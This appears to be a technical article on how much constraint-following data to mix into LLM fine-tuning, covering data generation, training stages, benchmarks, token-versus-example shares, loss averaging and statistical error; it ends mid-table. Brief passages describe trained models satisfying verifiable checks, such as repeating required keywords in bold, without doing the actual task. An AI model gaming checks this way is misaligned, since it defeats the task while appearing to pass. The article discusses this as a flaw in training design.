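# Mixing constraint-focused and general instruction data in fine-tuning

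## What constraint data and general data are, and why they are mixed

Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a pretrained language model, which only continues text, into one that answers requests. Developers fine-tune on a mixture of datasets because they want a single model to chat, recall facts, solve mathematics problems and write code. They also want it to follow a user's constraints on the answer, such as a word limit, a file format or a required phrase. This ability, often called precise instruction following, has its own training data, and developers have to decide how much of the mixture that data should make up.

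One question written twice shows the difference between the two kinds of data. The plain version reads "Why can I see the moon during the day?" The constrained version contains the same question and three requirements: the answer must be a table with the columns Reason and Explanation, no explanation may exceed 20 words, and the word "sunlight" must appear at least twice. (The question, the table and the word limit come from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*; the keyword requirement is an addition.)

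Suppose a writer supplies a good response to each version. Training on the plain pair pushes the model towards an accurate explanation in whatever form the writer chose, say three paragraphs. The prompt didn't ask for three paragraphs, so the model can only learn that form as a habit. In the constrained pair, the prompt specifies the form of the response. Over many such pairs with different requirements, the model can predict the responses well only by using the requirements in each prompt. The constrained pair probably teaches less astronomy, since a 20-word table cell leaves little room for it.

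Constraint data are training examples whose instructions state explicit requirements for the response, such as length, format, keywords, style or content. General data are the rest of the mixture, including ordinary chat, knowledge, mathematics, code and other tasks without deliberately added constraints. The constraint share is the fraction of the mixture that is constraint data, normally measured by number of examples. Adherence is how often a model's responses satisfy the constraints in their prompts.

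The two kinds of data overlap, because real users write constraints too. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, for prompts that contained constraints. A general dataset like this therefore includes some constraint examples that no one added on purpose.

Most constraint data are synthetic, and developers have three main ways of making them:

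- They add constraints to existing prompts. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Conifer*, had GPT-4 rephrase user queries, list constraints that would suit each one, work some of them into the query and then answer it.
- They generate prompts from personas. Lambert and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short description of a person and a sample constraint, and had it write a new constrained request to match.
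- They derive constraints from finished responses. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, took existing pairs of instruction and response, had a model describe requirements that the response already met, and wrote those into the instruction.

Qi and colleagues chose this reverse order because even strong models often break constraints, so a generated response can contradict its prompt. Writing the constraints to fit an existing response avoids most of these contradictions. For example, if a response has 340 words, a script counts them and writes a length requirement whose range includes 340.

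### Where constraint data enters training

Fine-tuning often runs in stages. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, has three training stages, each of which can include constraint data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Training on a constraint example minimises $-\log P(y \mid x, c)$, where $x$ is the task, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response. A general example has no $c$, so its loss is $-\log P(y \mid x)$. Constraint examples are ordinary training pairs shuffled in with the general ones, and the loss has no separate term for following the constraints. If an example response exceeds its word limit, SFT trains the model to exceed the limit too.

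Preference tuning works on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the whole prompt, $y_c$ the preferred response, $y_r$ the rejected response, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model at the start of the stage, and $\sigma$ the logistic function; $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ may drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. At this stage, constraint data consists of pairs in which the rejected response breaks a requirement. To get such pairs, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a prompt with one constraint relaxed, and used the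 response to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response to the original. That response may otherwise be a competent answer, which focuses the contrast on the constraint.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses. The model writes its own, a program checks them, and the model receives a fixed reward for each one that passes and nothing for the others. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting version. Here, constraint data takes the form of prompts, each with its own checking function. Code must be able to check the constraint, which rules out a request such as "write with a funny tone". All three moon constraints would qualify, but the checks would not cover the explanation itself, so a nonsensical table containing "sunlight" twice would earn the full reward.

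### What a mixture has to balance

A model trained on too little constraint data tends to miss constraints. General data teaches it a usual form for each type of answer and seldom trains it to depart from that form. Sun and colleagues say that open models in particular struggle when an instruction has several complex constraints. Missing a constraint can matter even when the content is right. For example, a program that expects pure JSON cannot parse the output if the model adds a friendly opening line.

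Too much constraint data can weaken a model's other abilities, partly by displacing general data. If the amount of training is fixed, each constraint example replaces a general one, such as a mathematics problem or a conversation. If the amount grows, general examples still make up a smaller share of the training data. Lambert and colleagues describe balancing the proportions of datasets for different skills as a key challenge of SFT.

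The other is distortion, where the model learns to obey the constraint but does the task worse. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. A usable recipe repeats words, so the model has to compromise either the recipe or the constraint, and training that rewards only the constraint pushes it to compromise the recipe. In an extreme case from the same paper, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices and requires certain keywords, a minimum length and highlighted passages. The output just repeats the required words in bold and doesn't attempt the question.

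Developers need several kinds of benchmarks to judge a mixture, because adherence scores alone would not reveal damage to chat quality or reasoning, and chat or reasoning scores alone would not reveal ignored constraints.

### Benchmarks for adherence

The most widely used benchmark for constraint following is IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023). It has 541 prompts, built from 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as word counts, required or forbidden keywords, JSON output, all-lowercase text and no commas. Most prompts contain one to three constraints.

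IFEval yields four scores by combining two choices about how to score responses. One is whether to count constraints or prompts. The instruction-level score is the percentage of constraints met, and the prompt-level score is the percentage of prompts for which the response met every constraint. Suppose a model answers two prompts, one with a single constraint and one with three, and breaks one of the three. Its instruction-level score is 75 percent, because it met three of the four constraints, and its prompt-level score is 50 percent, because it met every constraint in one of the two prompts.

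The other choice is between strict and loose checking. Strict checking tests the response as written, so a required closing phrase fails if the model has put it in bold with asterisks. Loose checking also tests the response with the asterisks, the first line, or the last line removed, and with combinations of these removals, and it accepts the response if any version passes. This passes answers that a reader would accept, but it also passes some real failures, since an overlong response can fit its limit once the first line is removed. Two IFEval figures are comparable only if they use the same score, and published figures differ in this. Lambert and colleagues report prompt-level loose accuracy, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) gives the average of all four scores.

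IFEval does not measure whether a response is a good answer. Its prompts are only in English, so *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) was built to cover French, Japanese and Spanish. Developers also often build constraint data from IFEval's own list of constraint types. The persona prompts of Lambert and colleagues, for example, cover the same 25 types, so a high score may reflect practice on those types more than a general ability to follow constraints.

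Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test for this. It contains 300 prompts with 58 new types of constraint, also checked by code, such as keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions. The requests come from WildChat conversations that had not been public. In the single-turn setting, the prompt includes both the task and the constraint. In the multi-turn setting, the user first gets an ordinary answer, then asks for a rewrite that meets the constraint. IFBench covers only constraints that code can verify, and Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of them may seem contrived.

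FollowBench also covers constraints on style and content. Its 820 instructions span five levels, and each level adds one constraint to the instruction from the level before. Code checks the responses where fixed rules suffice, and GPT-4 judges the open-ended ones after it is given the successive versions of the instruction. Jiang and colleagues compute two rates at each level. Suppose a level has $m$ instructions with $n$ constraints each, and the response to instruction $i$ meets $k_i$ of them. The hard satisfaction rate is the fraction of instructions for which $k_i = n$. The soft satisfaction rate is $(k_1 + \dots + k_m)/(mn)$, the fraction of all the constraints that the responses meet.

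The two rates correspond to IFEval's prompt-level and instruction-level scores. The hard rate falls quickly as constraints accumulate. A model that met each constraint independently 90 percent of the time would meet all five at level 5 in about 59 percent of cases. FollowBench scores depend on the judge and on the benchmark's broad definition of a constraint. Its "situation" category adds background, such as a small child at home, and its "example" category tests whether a model keeps to a pattern among distracting examples. Neither closely resembles the explicit requirements in most constraint data, so the category scores are often more informative than the average.

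*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval to 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. A response counts as correct only if it follows every rule given so far, including those from earlier turns (*Sabiá-4 Technical Report*, 2026). A model can therefore score low because it loses track of the conversation or is weak in a language, as much as because it has trouble with constraints.

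### Benchmarks for chat quality, reasoning and knowledge

AlpacaEval 2 measures chat quality by comparing a model's answers with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, on 805 instructions typical of what people typed into an early chatbot demo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Such judges favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length between the two answers, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

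*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the regression behind AlpacaEval's length correction needs both long and short answers from a model to separate length from quality, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. The estimate could therefore be unreliable for a model whose answers have all become short. Judges of this kind can also reward the presence of lists, so constraint data full of bullet points might raise a win rate for that reason alone.

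MT-Bench also uses a GPT-4 judge, but the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 instead of comparing it with a baseline. It has 80 two-turn questions across areas such as writing, reasoning and coding. With so few questions, small differences in score mean little. Dubois and colleagues list MT-Bench among the evaluations open to the same superficial biases.

Four benchmarks with fixed answers cover reasoning and knowledge. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems, and MATH has competition problems. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains many types of difficult reasoning tasks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across academic subjects that requires factual recall and some reasoning. All four score the final answer, so they don't measure whether the explanation was clear or the working was sound.

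These scores also depend on finding the answer in the text. For GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues take the last number in the response, so a correct solution followed by a postscript containing another number counts as wrong. For MATH, they look for the answer in three ways, because models often ignored the expected format. This matters for constraint data because it trains a model to vary things like closing lines and markup. When a score falls after the mixture changes, the model may be reasoning less well or only presenting its answers differently, and the quickest way to tell is to read a sample of the outputs.

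## Measuring the share and comparing mixtures fairly

A constraint share of "10 percent" can describe quite different mixtures, depending on what the developer counts. Suppose a mixture has 30,000 constraint examples whose responses average 250 tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads and writes), and 270,000 general examples whose responses average 750. The constraint examples make up 10 percent of all examples but about 3.6 percent of response tokens (7.5 million out of 210 million).

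The gap depends on the lengths. If $s$ is the share by examples, and $r$ is the average length of a constraint response divided by that of a general one, the share by tokens is

$$\frac{rs}{rs + 1 - s}.$$

Here $r$ is one third. A developer who wanted 10 percent by tokens would need 25 percent by examples, or 75,000 of the 300,000.

Real mixtures also show this gap between share by examples and share by tokens. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* lists an early fine-tuning mixture for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Tülu 3's persona-based constraint set made up 31.0 percent of the mixture's examples but 17.5 percent of its tokens. Another 835 examples with long written-out reasoning made up 0.9 percent of the examples but nearly 11 percent of the tokens. A few long reasoning examples can therefore shrink the constraint share by tokens while barely changing it by examples. Hugging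 Face advises balancing mixtures by tokens.

The share also depends on which tokens are counted. Fine-tuning code often skips the user's prompt when it computes the loss, so the model learns only from responses. Constraint examples tend to have long prompts relative to their answers, so counting whole conversations would overstate their share. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, avoid this by counting only the response tokens that enter the loss. In one mixture of 264,612 conversations, they set constraint data at 10 percent of these tokens.

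### Which share the training code uses

The training code determines which of the two figures matters more for learning. Lambert and colleagues found the problem when models trained with their own code scored worse than models trained elsewhere. They traced most of the gap to how the code averaged the loss.

Take a batch of two examples with $n_1$ and $n_2$ response tokens, and let $l_1$ and $l_2$ be their losses, each summed over its tokens. If the code processes both examples together, it computes

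$$L = \frac{l_1 + l_2}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

To save memory, developers often feed a batch through in pieces and combine the results, a technique called gradient accumulation. If each example is its own piece and the code averages within each piece first, the loss becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l_1}{n_1} + \frac{l_2}{n_2}\right).$$

The first formula gives every token the same weight, and the second gives every example the same weight. With a 250-token constraint response and a 750-token general one, the constraint response has a quarter of the weight under the first formula and half under the second. Across the whole mixture of 300,000 examples, constraint data has 3.6 percent of the weight under the first and 10 percent under the second. A memory setting can therefore nearly triple the weight of the constraint data without changing the dataset. Splitting a batch across several processors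 can have the same effect.

Lambert and colleagues fixed this by summing the losses instead of averaging them, which gives all tokens equal weight however the code splits the batch. The sum is much larger than an average, so they had to choose a new learning rate.

Many setups fall between the two formulas. If each piece holds several examples, the code weights tokens equally within a piece and pieces equally within the batch. Packing joins short examples into one long training sequence. The resulting sequences are nearly equal in length, so averaging over them comes close to weighting tokens equally. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a later family of open models, accordingly gives its SFT batch size in tokens.

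Weight in the loss is only a rough guide to how much a model learns. Tokens that the model already predicts well change it little, and it may learn more about constraints from a short response that meets five requirements than from a long essay that meets one. The number of distinct examples also determines how many combinations of requirements the model sees. A developer should therefore report the share both ways, along with the average response lengths and how the loss was averaged.

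### Four ways to compare mixtures

Let $N$ be the total number of examples and $s$ the constraint share, so a mixture has $sN$ constraint examples and $(1-s)N$ general ones. Published experiments change these quantities in four ways, and the table shows each applied to the mixture above.

| Design | Constraint examples | General examples | Share | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mixture | 30,000 | 270,000 | 10% | |
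| Fixed-total sweep | 60,000 | 240,000 | 20% | Less general data |
| Additive comparison | 67,500 | 270,000 | 20% | More training |
| Leave-out comparison | 0 | 270,000 | 0% | Less training |
| Replacement | 30,000 from another source | 270,000 | 10% | Length, style and types of constraint |

A fixed-total sweep most closely matches the practical choice of what share to use, since training budgets are usually limited. But raising the share $s$ also removes general data. If the mathematics score falls when the share goes from 10 to 20 percent, the cause may be the added constraint data or the loss of the 30,000 general examples it replaced.

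*Olmo 3* gives a small example from a different kind of training, which taught a model to handle long documents. When the model was trained on 10 billion tokens, a mixture with 66 percent long documents lowered scores on a set of general benchmarks by 2.5 points, and one with 34 percent lowered them by 0.8. This was enough to choose between the two mixtures, but it doesn't establish whether the loss came from adding long documents or from removing short ones. It also doesn't show at what share the loss begins, because it compares only two mixtures.

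The developer can separate the two explanations with one extra run, training on the original 30,000 constraint examples and the reduced set of 240,000 general ones. If the mathematics score also falls in this run, the missing general data explains at least part of the loss. If it falls only with 60,000 constraint examples, the added constraint data is the more likely cause.

A fixed total also needs a unit, either examples or tokens. If the total is fixed at 300,000 examples, raising the constraint share from 10 to 20 percent cuts the response tokens from 210 million to 195 million, because constraint responses are shorter. With packing, that means about 7 percent fewer training steps. Holding the total number of tokens constant avoids this but increases the number of examples.

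Additive comparisons keep all the general data, which suits a developer who has a finished mixture and wants to know whether to add a new dataset. But the model also trains for longer, which can raise scores by itself. A fair control would add 37,500 extra general examples instead of the new constraint examples. The constraint data's share of the mixture also rises more slowly than its size. Doubling the constraint set to 60,000 examples brings its share only to 18 percent.

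Leave-out comparisons measure what a dataset contributes given everything else in the mixture. They can understate the value of constraint data, because ordinary conversations also contain some constraints and can partly make up for the loss. They also compare only the original share with zero, so they don't show whether half the data would have done as well. Developers sometimes remove several kinds of data at once. Lambert and colleagues, for example, removed mathematics and code examples along with the constraint examples when they left out their persona-generated data.

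Replacing one constraint set with another keeps $s$ the same, so the comparison gives no direct information about the share. Developers use it to compare dataset quality, but the sets usually differ in several ways, such as which model wrote the responses and how closely the constraints resemble those in the benchmark. Response length may also differ. If the new responses averaged 500 tokens, the share by tokens would rise from 3.6 to 6.9 percent while the share by examples stayed at 10 percent.

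### How much scores vary by chance

Small differences in scores can mislead even in a well-designed comparison. Two runs on the same mixture with different random seeds give different models, because the seed determines things like the order of the examples. When Lambert and colleagues trained their SFT models with several seeds, the benchmark average ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 70.0 to 72.6 for the one with 70 billion. At the larger size, a one-point gain with a new mixture could easily come from the seed. Scores on a single benchmark probably vary more, because averaging cancels some of the variation.

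*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested eleven proportions of a mixture of opinion data, which has no obvious connection to constraints or arithmetic. IFEval, GSM8K and MMLU scores still changed noticeably on occasion, mostly after SFT, but with no consistent pattern across models or benchmarks. In a constraint sweep, a single high score at a middle proportion could be the same kind of variation.

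A benchmark is also only a sample of the prompts that its makers might have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a score $p$ on $n$ pass-or-fail questions as

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A prompt-level IFEval score of 73 percent on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 69 to 77 percent.

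Part of that error comes from the model rather than the choice of prompts, because a model that samples its words at random can pass a prompt once and fail it the next time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that in repeated evaluations from the development of Olmo 3, the standard deviation on IFEval averaged 0.88 points across 14 models with three runs each. Averaging scores over several answers per prompt reduces this part of the error. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, going from one answer per question to four halves the total variance. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour.

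Comparing two models prompt by prompt gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them than comparing their overall scores. Suppose model A passes 395 of the 541 IFEval prompts and model B passes 411, a difference of 3.0 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference and a 95% interval from −2.2 to 8.1, so B could be the worse model. If B passes 36 prompts that A fails and A passes 20 that B fails, the models agree on the other 485, which contribute almost nothing to the uncertainty. Accounting for this reduces the standard error to 1.4 points and narrows the interval to between 0.3 and 5.7.

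Pairing works because the same prompts tend to be hard for both models. In an unpaired comparison, one model might score higher because it happened to get easier prompts, which can't happen when both models answer the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the effect of pairing across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, two models scoring near 50 percent must differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison to reach the usual 5 percent significance level. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

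Wang also found that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. By this rule of thumb, the standard error for a published IFEval score of 73 percent is again 1.9 points, so a difference under about 3.7 points is weak evidence unless the developers report a better estimate of the error. Models from the same starting checkpoint may agree more often than the rule implies, as in the example with 56 disagreements.

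Some scores combine related results, such as the several constraints in one IFEval response or the five levels of one FollowBench instruction. Treating these results as independent underestimates the standard error, by a factor of three in one of Miller's reading-comprehension examples. Grouping all results from the same original prompt when calculating the standard error corrects this.

Pairing doesn't account for variation between training seeds. A paired test can establish that one trained model B beats one trained model A, but another model trained on B's mixture might not. Wang also points out that developers who vary only the seed miss the error that comes from the choice of questions. A claim about mixtures needs both repeated training runs and an estimate of the error from the questions.

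### Running a sweep

The procedure below assumes SFT and a total of 300,000 examples. The particular numbers are suggestions and should change with the budget.

1. **Fix everything except the mixture.** Choose the starting model, learning rate, number of passes through the data, packing and loss averaging before the first run. Hugging Face found that packing noticeably lowered IFEval on a small dataset at the same batch size, probably because the model made fewer updates, and that skipping the prompt in the loss affected IFEval more than other benchmarks. A change in either could pass for an effect of the share. If the code weights tokens equally, hold the total number of response tokens constant too.

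2. **Try shares that double.** Start with 0, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent by examples. Gains from constraint data often come early, so the low end needs more points than an evenly spaced sweep would give it. With the response lengths used above, these shares correspond to about 0, 0.8, 1.7, 3.6, 7.7 and 18 percent by tokens. Each larger constraint set should contain the smaller ones, and general examples should leave the mixture at random so that the balance of chat, mathematics and code stays the same.

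3. **Screen with one run per share, then repeat the contenders.** After six single runs, train three new models each for the zero share, the most promising share and the next one below it. Base the final comparison on the new runs only. The highest of six noisy scores is probably high partly by luck, so reusing it would overstate the gain. Luo and colleagues used three repeats to compare two starting checkpoints, with matched data orders. In one setting the GSM8K differences were 3.3, 1.2 and 1.6 points. All three favoured the same checkpoint, but any one of them would have been a poor estimate of the size of the effect. The whole plan takes 15 runs. Hugging Face's small SFT experiments took 30 to 90 minutes each on eight H100 processors, so at that scale it would need less than a day. Larger models need their own repeats, given how much more the scores of Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model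 varied.

4. **Test constraints that training did not cover.** Track IFEval, but judge the share mainly on types of constraint that appear nowhere in the training data. IFBench serves this purpose, provided that no one has added its constraint types to the mixture. Lambert and colleagues built a similar held-out set, IFEval-OOD. If only the IFEval score rises with the share, the extra examples are mostly giving practice on familiar constraints.

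5. **Track general abilities with the same care.** A reasonable minimum is length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 for chat, GSM8K or MATH for reasoning, and MMLU for knowledge. To separate weaker reasoning from a change in presentation, score the mathematics answers in two ways, as Luo and colleagues did: once with a flexible search for the final number and once counting only explicitly marked answers. Someone should also talk to the models. Hugging Face once found that a bug had removed the custom system messages (standing instructions set before the conversation) from every training example. The benchmark scores looked fine, and fixing the bug didn't change them.

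6. **Check for contamination before training.** If benchmark prompts have leaked into the constraint data, a higher share gives the model more practice on them, and the leak produces just the rising curve that the developer hopes to see. Lambert and colleagues looked for sequences of eight tokens common to a training example and a test prompt. They counted a test prompt as overlapping if such sequences covered more than half of its tokens, and flagged a dataset if it overlapped with more than 2 percent of any benchmark. This catches copied text but not a familiar type of constraint in new words, so the developer should also compare the lists of constraint types.

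7. **Write down the stopping rule first.** One possible rule is to choose the smallest share whose held-out constraint score is within 3 points of the best, provided that the 95 percent interval for each general benchmark rules out a loss of more than 2 points. The sweep goes no higher once two successive doublings have each added less than 3 points, or once the interval for a general benchmark lies entirely below −2.

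The condition on general benchmarks requires evidence that any loss is small. This is stricter than requiring no significant loss, because a noisy test will often miss a real loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes in advance how large a difference can be and still count as small. It also tests a model against itself to see how often the method reports a difference that isn't there. The equivalent for a mixture sweep is to compare runs that share a mixture and differ only in seed.

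The margins have to be wide enough for the benchmarks to detect. By Miller's formula, a paired comparison with a standard error of 1.4 points has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 3.9 points. Detecting a 2-point difference with the same reliability would take about 2,000 prompts, nearly four times as many as IFEval has. IFBench has only 300 prompts, and its standard error at a score of 40 percent is 2.8 points. A developer who needs a narrower margin has to average over more answers and more runs, or write more prompts.

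Comparing more shares on more benchmarks also makes a false positive more likely. Five nonzero shares on five benchmarks make 25 comparisons with the zero share, and at the 5 percent level about one of them will look significant by chance even if the share has no effect. Naming one main constraint score in advance reduces the problem, and standard corrections for multiple comparisons address the rest. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that includes these corrections along with paired and grouped tests.

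## Choosing a share for supervised fine-tuning: Conifer, Tulu 3 and later recipes

The share of constraint data varies widely across published SFT mixtures. It was about a fifth of the mixture in which Sun and colleagues tested Conifer, and about 3 percent of the mixture Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3. Both mixtures improved adherence. Two later recipes also have published counts, SmolTalk and the mixture for the "Think" models in *Olmo 3*. Hugging Face built SmolTalk for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and described it in *SmolLM2* (2025). The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer.

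| Recipe | Constraint examples | All examples | Constraint share | Passes | Constraint examples over all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conifer with ShareGPT | 13,606 | about 66,600 | 20.4% | 4 | 54,000 |
| Tülu 3 | 29,980 | 939,344 | 3.2% | 2 | 60,000 |
| SmolTalk | 36,200 | 1.1 million | 3.3% | 2 | 72,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 358,915 | 2,268,468 | 15.8% | 2 | 718,000 |

Conifer and Tulu 3 each compare their own mixture with one that has no dedicated constraint data, but neither tests a range of shares. Their results show that 20 percent and 3 percent can work, but half or double those shares might have worked as well or better. The two later recipes have the same limitation.

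Other recipes report the share in ways that don't fit the table. Constraint data made up 10 percent of the tokens in the mixture that Luo and colleagues used and 17.5 percent of the tokens in Hugging Face's early SmolLM3 mixture. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes open models for Portuguese, lists 35 million tokens of structured output in a mixture of about 874 million, or 4.0 percent. Structured output is only one kind of constraint, and the mixture's large general category may contain others.

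A list of datasets is not enough to work out the share of constraint data in a mixture, because each dataset can have a different weight. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes fine-tuning on SmolTalk2, the successor to SmolTalk. SmolTalk2 has 25 parts, including Tülu 3's persona data, with weights from 0.02 to 1.0. If the weight is the fraction of a dataset that enters the mixture, a set of 30,000 constraint examples contributes all 30,000 at a weight of 1.0 and 600 at 0.02.

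### How developers arrived at these shares

In most of these recipes, the share depended on how much constraint data the developers had managed to make.

Sun and colleagues began with 6,000 user queries from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 rephrased each query in at least three ways, then wrote up to five versions of each rephrased query with progressively more constraints. It tended to add content constraints, so the team had it add format or number constraints to 1,000 of the instructions. These constraints came from a list of 32, which the team had checked by hand to keep them distinct from the benchmarks. Filtering left 35,613 instructions.

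Sun and colleagues then grouped the instructions into conversations. In 10,302 of these, the user asks for the easiest version first and works up to the hardest. Another 3,304 contain what they call process feedback. In 977 of those, the response explains how it meets each format or number constraint. In the other 2,327, GPT-4 points out which constraints a first response missed and then writes a new response. They added all 13,606 conversations to 53,000 from ShareGPT, so the constraint-focused data made up 20.4 percent of the mix.

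Lambert and colleagues built their mixture in more stages:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the mixture from their previous release, Tülu 2, and identified the skills in which the result lagged behind the best models.
2. For each of these skills, they collected public datasets and generated new ones.
3. They trained separate models for single skills and kept whichever mixture scored best on the skill in question, ignoring every other benchmark. The scores of these specialists served as rough upper bounds.
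4. They combined the specialist mixtures into one.
5. They added or removed datasets to help skills that still lagged, cut down very large datasets, and removed examples that overlapped with the benchmarks.

The upper bounds help developers judge a combined mixture. If a specialist scores 80 on IFEval and the combined model scores 73, better mixing could add roughly 7 points, and the developer can decide whether that gain is worth a loss elsewhere. If the specialist also scores only 73, a larger share of the same data is unlikely to help, and the developer needs better constraint data.

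Mathematics takes up 36 percent of the final Tülu 3 mixture, code 15 percent and safety 12 percent. The team included the whole persona-generated set of 29,980 constraint examples rather than cutting it to reach a target share, so the 3.2 percent share depends on how many examples they generated for SFT. They kept another 65,530 constraint prompts for preference tuning and RLVR.

SmolTalk's developers started with 550,000 generated instructions with constraints, each paired with a response. They discarded those with conflicting constraints or incorrect responses, which left 56,300. They then removed every example that shared a long word sequence with an IFEval prompt, more than a third of the remainder, which left 36,200. Without that last step, constraint examples would have made up about 5 percent of SmolTalk, and IFEval scores would have been less trustworthy.

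The Olmo 3 team tested each type of data on top of a small base mixture. Nearly every type helped on at least one benchmark, so the final mixture includes some of each. For the constraint data, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the responses, and the team kept only those that a program confirmed met every constraint.

The 15.8 percent share of constraint data in Olmo 3 depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The mixture repeats many mathematics, science and code prompts with different responses, often up to 16 times. If every such prompt appeared 16 times, constraint data would make up about 38 percent of the distinct prompts. By tokens, its share is probably below 15.8 percent, because solutions to hard mathematics problems are very long.

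### How much the constraint data improved adherence

Sun and colleagues ran an additive comparison on two base models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. Each baseline was the same model trained on ShareGPT alone. The IFEval figures below are prompt-level, and the FollowBench figures are hard satisfaction rates. InFoBench also uses a GPT-4 judge and breaks each complex instruction into simple criteria.

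| Benchmark | Mistral-7B, ShareGPT | Mistral-7B, with Conifer | LLaMA-2-13B, ShareGPT | LLaMA-2-13B, with Conifer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 43.4 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 47.5 |
| IFEval, strict | 37.5 | 45.8 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| FollowBench, level 1 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| FollowBench, level 2 | 51.2 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| FollowBench, level 3 | 43.0 | 49.3 | 45.8 | 48.4 |
| FollowBench, level 4 | 38.2 | 40.8 | 30.9 | 40.7 |
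| FollowBench, level 5 | 26.4 | 30.5 | 27.4 | 31.7 |
| FollowBench, average | 42.9 | 44.9 | 42.4 | 47.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 | 78.9 |

At these scores, the standard error on IFEval is about 2.1 points, so a difference under roughly 4.2 points is weak evidence of a real effect. A 20 percent share raised the score of Mistral-7B by 7.4 points, well above that threshold. The 0.4-point gain on LLaMA-2-13B could easily be chance.

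The reason for the difference is unclear because the setups differed in more than the base model. Sun and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for four passes and LLaMA-2-13B for three, with different training code and batch sizes. LLaMA-2-13B did improve on FollowBench, by 4.6 points on average and 9.8 at level 4. FollowBench's constraints on content and style more closely resemble most of Conifer's data.

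Mistral-7B lost 1.4 and 1.7 points at FollowBench's two easiest levels. Each level has only about 160 instructions, so the standard error is close to 4 points and these losses are not evidence of harm. Levels 3 to 5 all improved, but each gain is also too small to be convincing on its own. The soft satisfaction rate, which counts individual constraints, hardly changed (53.8 to 53.9). Mistral-7B apparently met about as many constraints as before but more often met every constraint in a prompt.

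Adding Conifer also increased the amount of training by about a quarter, which could have raised scores by itself. That is unlikely, because Sun and colleagues added over ten times as many examples in another baseline, and it scored only 44.0 on IFEval. For that baseline, they trained Mistral-7B on ShareGPT plus 143,000 examples from Evol-Instruct, a dataset of instructions that a language model rewrote to make them more complex.

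The content of the constraint data mattered more than its exact share. Without the process feedback, constraint data made up 16.3 percent of the mixture, but Mistral-7B scored only 44.2 on IFEval, 0.8 points higher than when trained on ShareGPT alone. Restoring only the 977 conversations whose responses include an explanation of how they meet the constraints raised the share to 17.5 percent and the score to 49.4. These are single runs, so the exact differences in score are uncertain. Even so, a developer who had tested only the version without feedback might have concluded that a 16 percent share has almost no effect.

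Conifer's advantage shrank when Sun and colleagues trained both Mistral-7B models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The ShareGPT model rose by 4.8 points to 48.2 on IFEval, and the Conifer model rose by 1.5 to 52.3. The gap narrowed from 7.4 points to 4.1, which is about as large as chance could produce. The ShareGPT model had apparently learned some of the same behaviour from the general preference data. A developer who plans to use DPO should therefore compare SFT shares again after that stage.

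Lambert and colleagues tested their data by leaving parts of it out. The example counts and shares in the table are based on the assumption that each removal took out the whole category.

| Tülu 3 8B, SFT only | Examples | Constraint share | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MATH |
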